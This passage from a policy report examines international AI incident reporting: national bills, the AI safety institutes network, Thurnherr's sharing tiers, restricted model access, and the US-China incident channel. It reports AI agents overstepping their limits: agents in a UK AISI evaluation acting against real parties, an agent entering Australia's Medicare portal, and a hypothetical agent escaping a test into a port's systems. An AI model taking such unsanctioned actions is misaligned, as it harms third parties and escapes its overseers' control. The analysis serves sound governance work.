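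Kenya's bill would require developers to assess systemic risks and would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers. Nigeria's bill would also require assessments from developers, and in both countries a regulator would accredit AI auditors. Schwab and colleagues write in their discussion that the bills would also require incident reporting, but their own coding shows no such duty in either. Kenya's only reporting provision is a promise in its 2025 national strategy to set up a reporting channel. The two bills are among the most demanding texts in the sample, but neither would give its government a right to a warning.

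Japan's approach may be more practical. Its guideline on government purchases of generative AI includes a reporting duty for suppliers, so a foreign developer that sells directly to a ministry would presumably have to report incidents to it. This duty is easier to enforce because it depends on a contract rather than on jurisdiction over the company, but it covers only what the government buys.

### Whether anyone files a report

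Schwab and colleagues coded what the texts require and did not check whether anyone complies. The World Internet Conference assessment also required some evidence of practice. It rated six of 24 countries as having "relatively stable" incident reporting. To qualify, a country needed an official channel for AI incidents, a formal obligation to use it, and a published record since 2024 of officials receiving or handling a specific case. The reporting did not have to cover near misses, so the count does not show whether the six countries share them.

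The number of deploying states with working systems may be even smaller, because the sample includes the United States and China, and France, Germany and Italy get credit for EU regulations. Only three of the countries, Egypt, Ethiopia and India, are lower-middle-income or low-income, so the assessment provides little evidence about poorer states.

The report warrants some caution because its writing group came entirely from institutions in China, one of the countries it assessed, and its contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance led the programme with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. However, the report publishes its criteria in detail and does not rank countries overall, which leaves less room for favouritism. Its low count for incident reporting also fits what Schwab and colleagues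 found by a different method.

### Leicht's case for governing deployment

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (2026), Anton Leicht argues that states without frontier developers should stop trying to bind foreign ones. He expects a developer that finds a foreign rule too burdensome to enlist the US government, which sees control over American AI as a strategic imperative. He thinks rules with effects abroad worked best when mid-level officials could negotiate them with few politicians watching, as with the EU's privacy law, and that AI now gets far too much attention for that. He also doubts that the safety rules in the EU's Code of Practice add enough to California's law to justify the effort.

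Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* (2026) adds that these states depend on Washington for access to the models. The first list of organisations allowed to use Anthropic's Mythos model included no firm or government outside the United States, and a later executive order gave the US government exclusive access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Such states have reason to limit their disputes with Washington, and Leicht would have them spend their political capital on defences against misuse and on protecting their economies. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that they can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

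Schwab and colleagues reply that these states have already made the change Leicht recommends, since most of their rules concern procurement, platforms, banks and public agencies. They see this as a different design, not a failed attempt to govern models. But if, as this reply implies, hardly anyone outside the EU has tried to bind a foreign developer, the study can't show that trying would work, and Korea's early experience suggests that Leicht has a point.

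Rules on deployment can still put pressure on developers. A state can punish a local hospital or bank without help from abroad, as Oxford Law Blogs (2024) points out, and those organisations want the developers that supply them to be regulated because they would get safer models. A government could let hospitals buy only from developers that promise prompt notice of failures. According to Schwab and colleagues, Leicht accepts purchasing conditions that require evidence about a model but sees favouring domestic suppliers as a step towards protectionism. Schwab and colleagues found no such preference in their sample, while Leicht says it already exists in large parts of Europe and East Asia. Both may be right, because Schwab and colleagues studied only safety rules.

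Relying on deployment is a problem because some incidents have no deployer. Nobody in Australia had bought or installed the agent that entered the Medicare portal. Leicht would presumably answer that Australia should have secured the portal better. That would have helped, but it would not have let Services Australia find out what the agent had already copied.

Leicht's objection also applies most strongly to rules that change how companies train their models. Sending a notice is a much smaller burden, and OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome a duty to do it. The White House would find it awkward to oppose such a duty because it has told the same companies to disclose incidents immediately. A narrow duty to notify an affected state might therefore survive pressure that would defeat a broader law.

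States too small to enforce even that could rely on the EU's powers. Schwab and colleagues suggest that a country keep its own database of serious incidents, sorted by the harm categories in the EU's Code, and share it with the AI Office. The Office can demand information from a developer or restrict its model, so a report from Kenya could lead to measures that Kenya cannot impose itself. Schwab and colleagues warn that the richer partner tends to set the agenda in such arrangements. In return for its data, a country should at least ask for the confidentiality arrangement that would let the Commission send reports back.

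## Sharing test results and training plans among AI safety institutes

Governments can also learn about advanced models from each other's AI safety institutes, without a reporting law. Ten of these institutes and similar offices belong to an international network. They have agreed on good ways to test models, but they have no duty to share the results with each other. When American companies kept some of their most capable models from the public in 2026, foreign governments had to seek access from the companies, and the US government could interrupt that access.

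### What the network's members share

Institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its *Mission statement* (2024) sets out four areas of work: research, testing, guidance on interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The statement does not mention incidents. Members plan to share research findings and the results of domestic tests "as appropriate", and a similar phrase qualifies the other two areas, so each institute decides for itself what to share.

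In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to a focus on the science of evaluation and names Britain as the network's coordinator. NIST, the standards agency that houses the US institute, said in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the institute would also use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests".

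Members have run three joint testing exercises. Singapore, Japan and the UK led one in February 2025 on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes this exercise and does not list the United States among the participants. A later exercise tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* lists participants in that exercise from nine of the ten members, all except the United States.

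The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science writes about evaluation methods. In February 2026 it published a list of agreed practices, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* introduces. It published its first full guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July. The guidance covers choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping logs, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Members plan to cover agents next. In a companion post, the French institute advises evaluators with little money to start with light tests and run deeper ones only if these find something.

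The United States is the only member that hosts a frontier developer by Schwab and colleagues' computing test. China, the other host state, is not a member. The other nine members receive methods, software and the results of exercises they run together. These are useful because an institute that can test a model in its own country's languages may find failures the developer missed. But a ministry cannot learn from a testing manual that a model due next month can break into its payroll system, so an institute with early access has to share that result.

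### Thurnherr's three tiers

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes a way to decide which results to share. She treats Britain and the United States as homes of frontier companies and asks what their institutes should send to the network in their own interest. Common standards would spare their companies conflicting demands from abroad and make it harder for developers to move somewhere with lax rules. Openness would also earn trust, and better-informed partners could take on some of the research. She weighs these benefits against the risks that information leaks and that companies stop cooperating.

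Once an institute has found something that seems worth sharing, it asks whether the information includes sensitive or proprietary material, and whether a leak could advance research into AI capabilities or increase risks to national security, for example by helping criminals or a rival state. The answer to each question can be no, unclear or yes. If both answers are no, the institute shares the information with the whole network. If either is yes, it withholds the information for now, though it might tell a trusted ally. Otherwise, it decides case by case. Of the nine possible pairs of answers, five lead to withholding and only one to sharing by default.

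Thurnherr's provisional sorting looks like this:

| Share by default | Decide case by case | Withhold from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of an AI incident | Test results, once the model is released | Results of pre-release tests, before release |
| Standards for testing models | Detailed testing methods | Access to unreleased models |
| Standards for managing risk | Preliminary safety research | Reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |
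| Testing software | Risk estimates and capability forecasts | Model weights and other proprietary information |
| Lessons in running an institute | | |

An incident definition reveals no company's secrets and doesn't help an attacker. Agreeing on one is useful because governments cannot pool their reports until they count the same events. Thurnherr expects shared definitions to make an international reporting system easier to set up.

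Whether to share test results for a released model is harder to decide. Outsiders can already examine the model, so competitors learn less from the results, and sharing them would help the institutes agree on what current models can do. But detailed results could still reveal a weakness to an attacker, and a developer may resent an institute that shares them without asking. Thurnherr would base the decision partly on how much detail the institute includes.

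Before release, competitors could use the same results to learn what a company is about to sell, and a rival state could use them to catch up. Thurnherr would therefore withhold pre-release results from the network.

### Useful warnings in the withheld tier

The framework does not account for how much harm a warning would prevent abroad. The benefits Thurnherr counts go mainly to the institute that shares, and once an institute decides that sharing is beneficial, only the risks determine the tier. An institute following the framework would therefore apply the same criteria for withholding to a result that could save a foreign hospital from an attack as to one of purely academic interest.

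Suppose an institute finds, two weeks before a model's release, that the model can exploit a known flaw in some payroll software. A foreign ministry that uses the software needs ten days to install the fix. If the institute warns the ministry at once, the ministry finishes four days before the release. If it waits until the release, anyone with the model has ten days to attack, and longer if the institute then has to decide whether to share.

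The tiers also depend on a release date, and some of the most capable models of 2026 had none for the general public. In April, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, only to about 50 organisations. An institute that treated such a model as unreleased could withhold its results indefinitely. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, the British institute instead published an assessment the week after the announcement. It found a significant leap in cyber ability but was not certain that the model could defeat well-defended systems. The assessment was enough to alert other governments but of little help to an attacker.

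Thurnherr has good reason to be cautious. An institute that cannot demand access to a model needs the company's permission to see it, and one serious leak could end that access and any future warnings. She also says that her categories are too broad and that institutes might be able to share less detailed incident reports. They could do the same with test results. In the payroll example, the institute could send only the name of the software and a date by which to install the repair. This might hint at the release date, but it would reveal nothing about how the model works, and the flaw is already known. The warning would then move from the withheld tier to the case-by-case tier, where its urgency could count in favor of sharing it.

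Canada's institute has since recommended more openness. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted actors such as governments and evaluation networks, and for developers. The institute advises evaluators to keep weapons-related test data and working attacks out of public reports, but says they could securely send results that document jailbreak methods to trusted parties, such as the network's members. Thurnherr leaves the sharing of detailed methods for drawing out dangerous abilities to case-by-case judgement. Canada stands to receive more of this material than it gives, which may explain some of the difference. The institute's advice sets no timetable, so an evaluator could follow it and still wait until after a release to share results.

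### Plans before and during training

A government would have more time to prepare if it knew that a company was about to train a more capable model. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, starts from the commitments that sixteen companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The companies promised to be open with the public unless the risks or commercial costs were too great, and to share more sensitive details with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments". Belfield lists eight things a company could disclose before a large training run and considers the objections to publishing each one.

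| What the company discloses | Main objection to publishing it |
|---|---|
| Start and end dates of training | Competitors could work out the release date |
| Amount of computing | Reveals costs and likely performance |
| Description of the training data | Gives away a competitive advantage |
| Expected abilities and risks, and whether they approach a risk threshold | Reveals likely performance |
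| How it will monitor the model during training | Could expose cyber weaknesses |
| Location, owner, power source and capacity of the computing clusters | Reveals costs and might attract attacks |
| Physical, staff and cyber security | Could expose weaknesses to attackers |
| Who will test the model, with what support and how much time | Little, since companies publish this later anyway |

Nearly all of this sharing would happen before training begins. During training, the company would watch for unexpected abilities as it had described, and would continue only if it judged the remaining risks to be below its thresholds. Belfield argues that the burden is small because companies already hold the information. Officials could also check the items for consistency, since the computing power, data and length of training should roughly match the abilities the company predicts. With advance notice,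 governments could prepare their cyber defences, police and schools, and institutes could keep staff free for testing.

The commitments in Belfield's proposal name only home governments as recipients, though a company could choose to treat a foreign government as a trusted actor. A home government could pass a training plan to its institute, which could send it to the network. But much of the plan is commercially sensitive, so under Thurnherr's framework the institute would probably withhold it. If companies and institutes followed both proposals, a deploying state could count on learning only what the company published. Such a state would probably benefit most from knowing the date and the expected risks. A company could publish the quarter in which it expects to finish training and whether it expects the model to cross a risk threshold. Competitors would learn much less from this than from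 the full plan.

### Early access to restricted models in 2026

Access to a model can be more useful to a government than a report about it, because officials can use the model to search their own systems for flaws. Some participants in Anthropic's pilot programme reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Anthropic has not said how serious the vulnerabilities were or how many the organisations have fixed.

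Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders* reports that only the American and British governments had access to Mythos Preview until June. Of eight European national cyber agencies that Politico contacted in April, only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, The Decoder reports. The German agency had learned something about how the model worked from those talks, but could not test it. Australia reportedly received a briefing without access. In the weeks after Anthropic announced the model, Australian cyber officials and financial regulators told local organisations to strengthen their security. A briefing may therefore be enough to act on, though the public announcement alone might have prompted the same advice.

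In May, Anthropic refused EU regulators access to Mythos, while OpenAI offered the EU its latest model, according to Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense*. Three Japanese banks reportedly received Mythos after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. The timing suggests that good relations with Washington helped the banks get access.

Anthropic then widened the programme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) made meeting security requirements a condition of entry and said the company had worked closely with the US government and others beforehand. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was to be the first EU body with access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful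 Mythos AI model to India* lists Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the other countries, and NATO reportedly joined. The recipients were often companies rather than ministries. The press lists, which may be incomplete, do not include Kenya or Singapore, both members of the institutes' network.

The June export order came ten days after that announcement, and officials first eased it only for "trusted" American firms, as the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reported. By 10 September the European Commission had confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5, according to The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026). Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, so the agency was already a version behind.

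Britain's position also weakened that month. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the British institute test it beforehand, the first time it had done so, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra days earlier. But on 25 September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that both companies would keep new models from the institute. The White House had reportedly asked them to wait for an American review. In October, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not list them all, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He conceded that a country reliant on someone else's technology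 has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Britain's institute tests models under voluntary agreements. It has no legal power to make a company hand over a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The European Commission can now evaluate models itself, but a company can avoid this by keeping a model off the European market. American agencies have less reason to worry about access. By the start of December, Anthropic had opened Mythos 5.2 to US public-sector security teams that pass its checks, unwire.hk reports.

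### The British institute reports its own near miss

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that AI agents in one of the institute's cyber evaluations took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards to measure what the models could do. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July 2026, and the institute stopped the tests within about an hour. It has found no resulting harm, so this was a near miss.

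The institute notified the online platform involved, contacted other affected parties and published an account on 4 August, the date given in Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. This took a week from the discovery. OpenAI took much longer to warn Services Australia, though it was working from older logs. The institute also disclosed that it had set up some tasks wrongly, had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live, and had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

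Under Thurnherr's framework, these findings would at best have been shared case by case, because they concern how a restricted model behaves with its safeguards off. The institute instead published them and named the models. This also informed governments outside the network, which a confidential notice to members would not have done.

An institute that is this open could lose its access. Four weeks after the disclosure, most of which concerned Anthropic's Mythos 5, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. Nothing published links the two events, and British officials saw the decision as part of a wider protectionist shift among American companies. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic kept working with the institute on the incident and that both published further findings on 23 October.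 Even so, an institute that relies on a developer's goodwill has to consider how the developer will react to its next report.

Near misses like this one could help the network agree on what counts as an incident. On 16 October three US agencies published voluntary practices for developers on "control incidents". Eurasia Review describes these as significant actions by highly capable agents that breach the limits on their task or on human oversight, without direction from an operator or an attacker. The British case appears to fit, and the Medicare intrusion probably does too. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the practices include notifying government, presumably the US government. Eurasia Review argues for a common international record of the agent's task, the limit it crossed, the evidence, how the operator contained it and what followed.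 Most of that can be written without revealing trade secrets or instructing attackers, so the network's members could exchange such records under Thurnherr's framework even if they still withheld full test results.

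## The US-China channel for AI incidents: the two main host states warn each other

China does not belong to the network of AI safety institutes, so the two main host states cannot use it to warn each other about their models. In September 2026 they agreed to set up their own channel. It could keep an AI accident from growing into a conflict that would harm many other countries, but it gives those countries no right to be told about the accident.

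### What the two governments agreed

After Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, the White House published a fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). According to the fact sheet, the two countries had established a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and had agreed to create a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.

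*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) prints both the American and Chinese texts. The Chinese text is almost identical but uses "AI" throughout. China's foreign ministry said it "respects" the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference is probably harmless, since the White House uses "SI" (super intelligence) for the whole technology. But an official who did not want to report an incident could argue that an ordinary model is not a super intelligence.

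The American announcement does not specify when the channel will start, which incidents justify using it, or what each side must disclose, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

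On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the United States had proposed notifications for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. A day later he spoke of an "incident line" and said the two sides still had to agree on the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers (*US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*). A national security threshold would exclude many incidents, including most of those that matter to a foreign health ministry.

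The dialogue is part of the trade talks. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, lead it because they already lead the economic negotiations, and they held the first session during the trade consultations of 20 to 23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The channel therefore has two powerful sponsors who meet often. But neither man's department specialises in testing models, and a tariff dispute could interrupt the work on AI. The tariff truce now runs only until January.

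### The November round

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. The channel would let either government promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Neither government has yet publicly given a more specific time limit than "promptly".

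Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks, but it does not mention the channel. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. Other governments therefore cannot know exactly what the two leaders agreed.

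The Taiwanese daily UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the officials' own meeting was due on 27 November. It is unclear whether the meeting took place or what it produced.

The two governments' earlier talks, held in Geneva in May 2024, show how such talks can go wrong. The United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The American side also used the meeting to complain about Chinese misuse of AI, as ABC News reported in *US cites 'misuse' of AI by China and others*. Both leaders back the new dialogue, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that this is not enough. It argues that the leaders will have created "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise a response.

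### How a warning would travel

In one hypothetical case, an American company's experimental agent escapes from a test and gets into a Chinese port's control system. Chinese engineers see commands arriving from American servers and cannot tell whether they are an accident or sabotage. Meanwhile, the company notices the escape and tells a federal agency, which decides the event is serious enough to report through the channel. An American official contacts a Chinese counterpart, who has to reach both the port and whoever is deciding how to respond.

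Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that the two sides would need named contact points, emergency procedures and a system for classifying incidents. With these, they could establish facts and intentions early, when a miscalculation is most dangerous. He thinks they can do this without trusting each other, because they only have to accept that they share some vulnerabilities.

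The Chinese official still needs a reason to believe the message, because a government that had ordered the attack could also call it an accident. A good notice would contain details that the port can check against its own logs, such as which accounts the agent used and when the company will shut it down. If the commands stop at the stated time, the damage ends and China has less reason to retaliate, though this doesn't prove the intrusion was an accident.

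A warning channel also needs someone to answer. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. The two militaries now meet regularly. They held talks on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and later that month in Shanghai they reviewed how they were applying their agreed rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*. An officer who calls about a near-collision can refer to those rules, but there is nothing similar yet for an official who calls about a runaway AI agent. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) therefore want the two governments to develop a habit of talking before they need it.

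### When the government has not heard either

A government can only share what it knows, and the companies have no formal part in the channel. Neither country's national law generally requires developers to report what their agents do to other parties' systems. If the Medicare portal had been a Chinese system, the US government would have had nothing to share for up to 54 days, because OpenAI did not yet know what its agent had done.

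Bessent has said that OpenAI's management, "not a bunch of agents", is responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, but holding management responsible doesn't ensure that he is told about such incidents. Gilad Abiri's Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) suggests that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. They could also discuss what developers must report, and how fast. If each government required its companies to tell its contact point within a day of discovering that an agent had entered a foreign system, the channel would at least carry what the companies know.

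Without such a duty, the channel could even make some accidents look worse. Assume that Chinese officials who discover an intrusion from America initially put the chance of a deliberate attack at 30 per cent. They believe that Washington reports every accident it knows about but hears of only half in time, and that it would falsely claim an accident in one deliberate attack out of five. If a notice arrives, the estimated chance of an attack falls to about 15 per cent:

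0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.15

If no notice arrives, it rises to about 41 per cent:

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.41

These numbers are invented, but in general, once a channel exists, an incident that comes without a warning looks more like an attack. In this example, half of all accidents would look more like attacks than they would without the channel. If Washington heard of 90 per cent of accidents in time, the chance that an incident without a warning was an attack would be higher still, at about 77 per cent, but only one accident in ten would come without a warning. The remedy is for developers to report faster and for governments to send an early message saying "we are looking into this" when they have nothing more to report.

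### What rivals can tell each other at low risk

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines how far different kinds of joint safety research would risk advancing dangerous capabilities, exposing sensitive information or giving a rival an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that cooperation may be suitable for shared protocols and for verification mechanisms, which let one side check another's claims about its AI.

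Their study concerns research, not emergency messages, but the same questions give a rough ranking of what an incident channel could carry.

| Information | Risk in telling a rival |
|---|---|
| Contact points, severity levels and message formats | Very low, because they reveal nothing about any model |
| That an incident has happened, where, when and whether it has stopped | Low, though embarrassing |
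| Signs by which a victim can recognise the agent | Low to moderate, because they may reveal a company's infrastructure |
| Methods for testing and monitoring models | Moderate, and dependent on the detail |
| How the agent got past its safeguards | High, at least until the developer has fixed the weakness |
| Model weights and training methods | Very high |

The first three rows contain most of what the Chinese port would need. Bessent's planned exchange on testing belongs in the fourth. Telling a rival how long to test a model and who should approve its release reveals little. Sharing the test itself is riskier, because exercises that measure how well a model breaks into networks could also help train a model to do it better.

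Verification could make notices more believable. For example, a company could regularly deposit a digital fingerprint of its agents' logs with an outside body. After an incident, it would release only the relevant extract, and the recipient could confirm that nobody had changed it since the deposit. This would reduce the need for trust but not remove it, because the company might have kept false or incomplete logs.

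The two governments have little trust in each other. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying US models by training on their outputs, an accusation China called groundless. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, and four days later Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Each government will search the other's notices for clues about how advanced its rival's models are. That is a good reason to keep notices short and to agree on their format before either government has to write one in a hurry.

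### What the channel does for everyone else

If a notice keeps the United States and China from fighting over an accident, almost every other country benefits, because such a conflict would hurt nearly all economies. The notice would especially help a state whose computers an agent had used along the way. Without it, China might suspect Vietnam if an American agent reached the Chinese port through hacked Vietnamese servers.

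The channel does not help, however, when an incident harms only a third state. Even if it had been working perfectly in June, it would not have helped Services Australia. Washington would have had no reason to tell Beijing about the Medicare intrusion, which did not affect China, and Australia is not part of the channel.

Outsiders face the hardest cases when every country is exposed. If an AI agent discovers a flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide, the two hosts could warn each other and quietly tell their own hospitals to install a repair, while hospitals in Kenya or Peru hear nothing. Hosts can already protect their own people privately. The channel lets them protect each other privately too, which removes one more source of pressure to issue a public warning.

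On the other hand, the channel weakens the excuse that a warning might help a rival. Once the United States has given China, its main rival, the facts about an incident, it can hardly tell Australia that they are too sensitive to share. A third state could use this argument only if it knew that a notice existed, so it would help if the two governments published at least the number of notices they exchange each year.

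### Two parties or more

The case for starting with two governments is strong. Between them, the United States and China can order most of the leading developers to shut a system down. Each has warnings the other wants, so neither has to rely on goodwill. A message between two contact points is also less likely to leak than one sent to dozens of governments. And the United States might not join a larger arrangement. Trump said before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In Shenzhen he declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", though he still accepted a two-party channel.

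Those who want wider access can point out that most users live in neither country and that people elsewhere may be the first to notice the damage. China makes a version of this argument. *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, published by Yeni Safak, reports that China's foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" for AI that serves everyone and wants the UN to have a central role. But the agreed text does not offer to share any information with other states, and Brookings lists the extension to international cooperation among the questions the two sides have yet to settle.

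It is reasonable for the United States and China to start with a channel between themselves, provided the protocols they write now don't shut other countries out. Each notice could name any other country where the incident has done or may do harm, and state which of the two governments will tell that country and by when. The nuclear notification convention already puts a comparable duty on the state where an accident happens. The affected country would not need a seat in the dialogue or access to the rest of the notice. Countries close to neither government would gain the most from such a rule, because the United States would probably warn Australia without it, and China would probably warn its own close partners.

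## Statements and a pilot led by states outside the US and China

While the United States and China were agreeing to warn each other about AI incidents, other governments started three voluntary initiatives to share information about incidents more widely. Norway and Finland launched a statement by political leaders in September 2026, Singapore proposed a pilot scheme for incident reports in October, and France gathered governments and companies to sign a declaration in November. Singapore's proposal departs furthest from existing laws, because the hospitals, ministries and firms that use AI models would supply the reports.

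| | Leaders' statement | Singapore's pilot | Paris call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 September | 28 October | 9 November |
| Backers | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Singapore, with an open invitation to others | 6 countries, 10 companies and 4 civil society groups |
| Who would report to whom | Governments to one another, on one reading | Users of the models to their governments, which would exchange the reports | Companies and governments, to recipients they have yet to settle |
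| What they would share | Serious safety incidents | Serious failures and near misses | Serious incidents, plus test results that are not sensitive |

### The leaders' statement

Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) around the time of the UN General Assembly in New York. It has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, as Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Eleven of the countries are European: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

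None of the twenty countries hosts a frontier developer by the computing test. The United States, China, Britain and France were missing at launch, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). By 28 October, the leaders of 11 more countries, including France, Switzerland, Cyprus and Sierra Leone, had added their names, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. This brought the total to 31 countries and the Commission.

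The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before they release a model. They ask UN member states to explore creating an international institution for AI. Their request to governments and regional organisations includes "shared reporting of serious safety incidents", which is their only mention of incidents.

News outlets have understood those words differently. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* took them to mean that governments should report serious incidents to each other. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* took them to mean shared methods of reporting. On the first reading, Kenya would hear about an incident that Germany knew of. On the second, both countries might fill in the same form but send it only to their own regulators, so neither would warn the other. The leaders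 may have wanted some of each, since they also ask for common standards.

Most of the signatories have little to share because they have no law requiring frontier developers to give them information. The European Commission has such a law, so Ursula von der Leyen's signature may matter more than any prime minister's. She could act on it by negotiating the confidentiality arrangements that would let the Commission pass reports to countries such as Kenya or Australia.

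Governments can support the principle more easily than they can apply it. The statement appeared with Anthony Albanese's name on it about two days after his office learned that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government portal, and three days before he told the public.

The leaders also want countries in all regions to have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. For poorer states, this access could matter as much as the reports. If Kenya received a technical alert it could not assess, it could forward the alert to an institute in Singapore or Canada and might get an answer in time to act. The leaders did not say who would provide such help or pay for it.

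Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* that President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. His opposition is a serious obstacle to a new UN institution but much less of one to shared reporting, because the signatories do not need American consent to tell each other what they already know.

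### Singapore's proposal

Støre and Stubb held a follow-up meeting online on 28 October with 22 countries and the European Commission. At the meeting, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a small incident-reporting pilot. According to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*, he said participants could start by agreeing on common incident categories and what information to share. They would then explore how to collect and exchange that information securely, and what they learned would guide any wider framework.

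Joining would be voluntary, and small groups of interested countries from different regions would develop the tools. Wong argued against building an "elaborate new international architecture" from the outset. About two dozen governments heard the proposal, but in CNA's account he named no participants or starting date, so the pilot had no signatories at that point.

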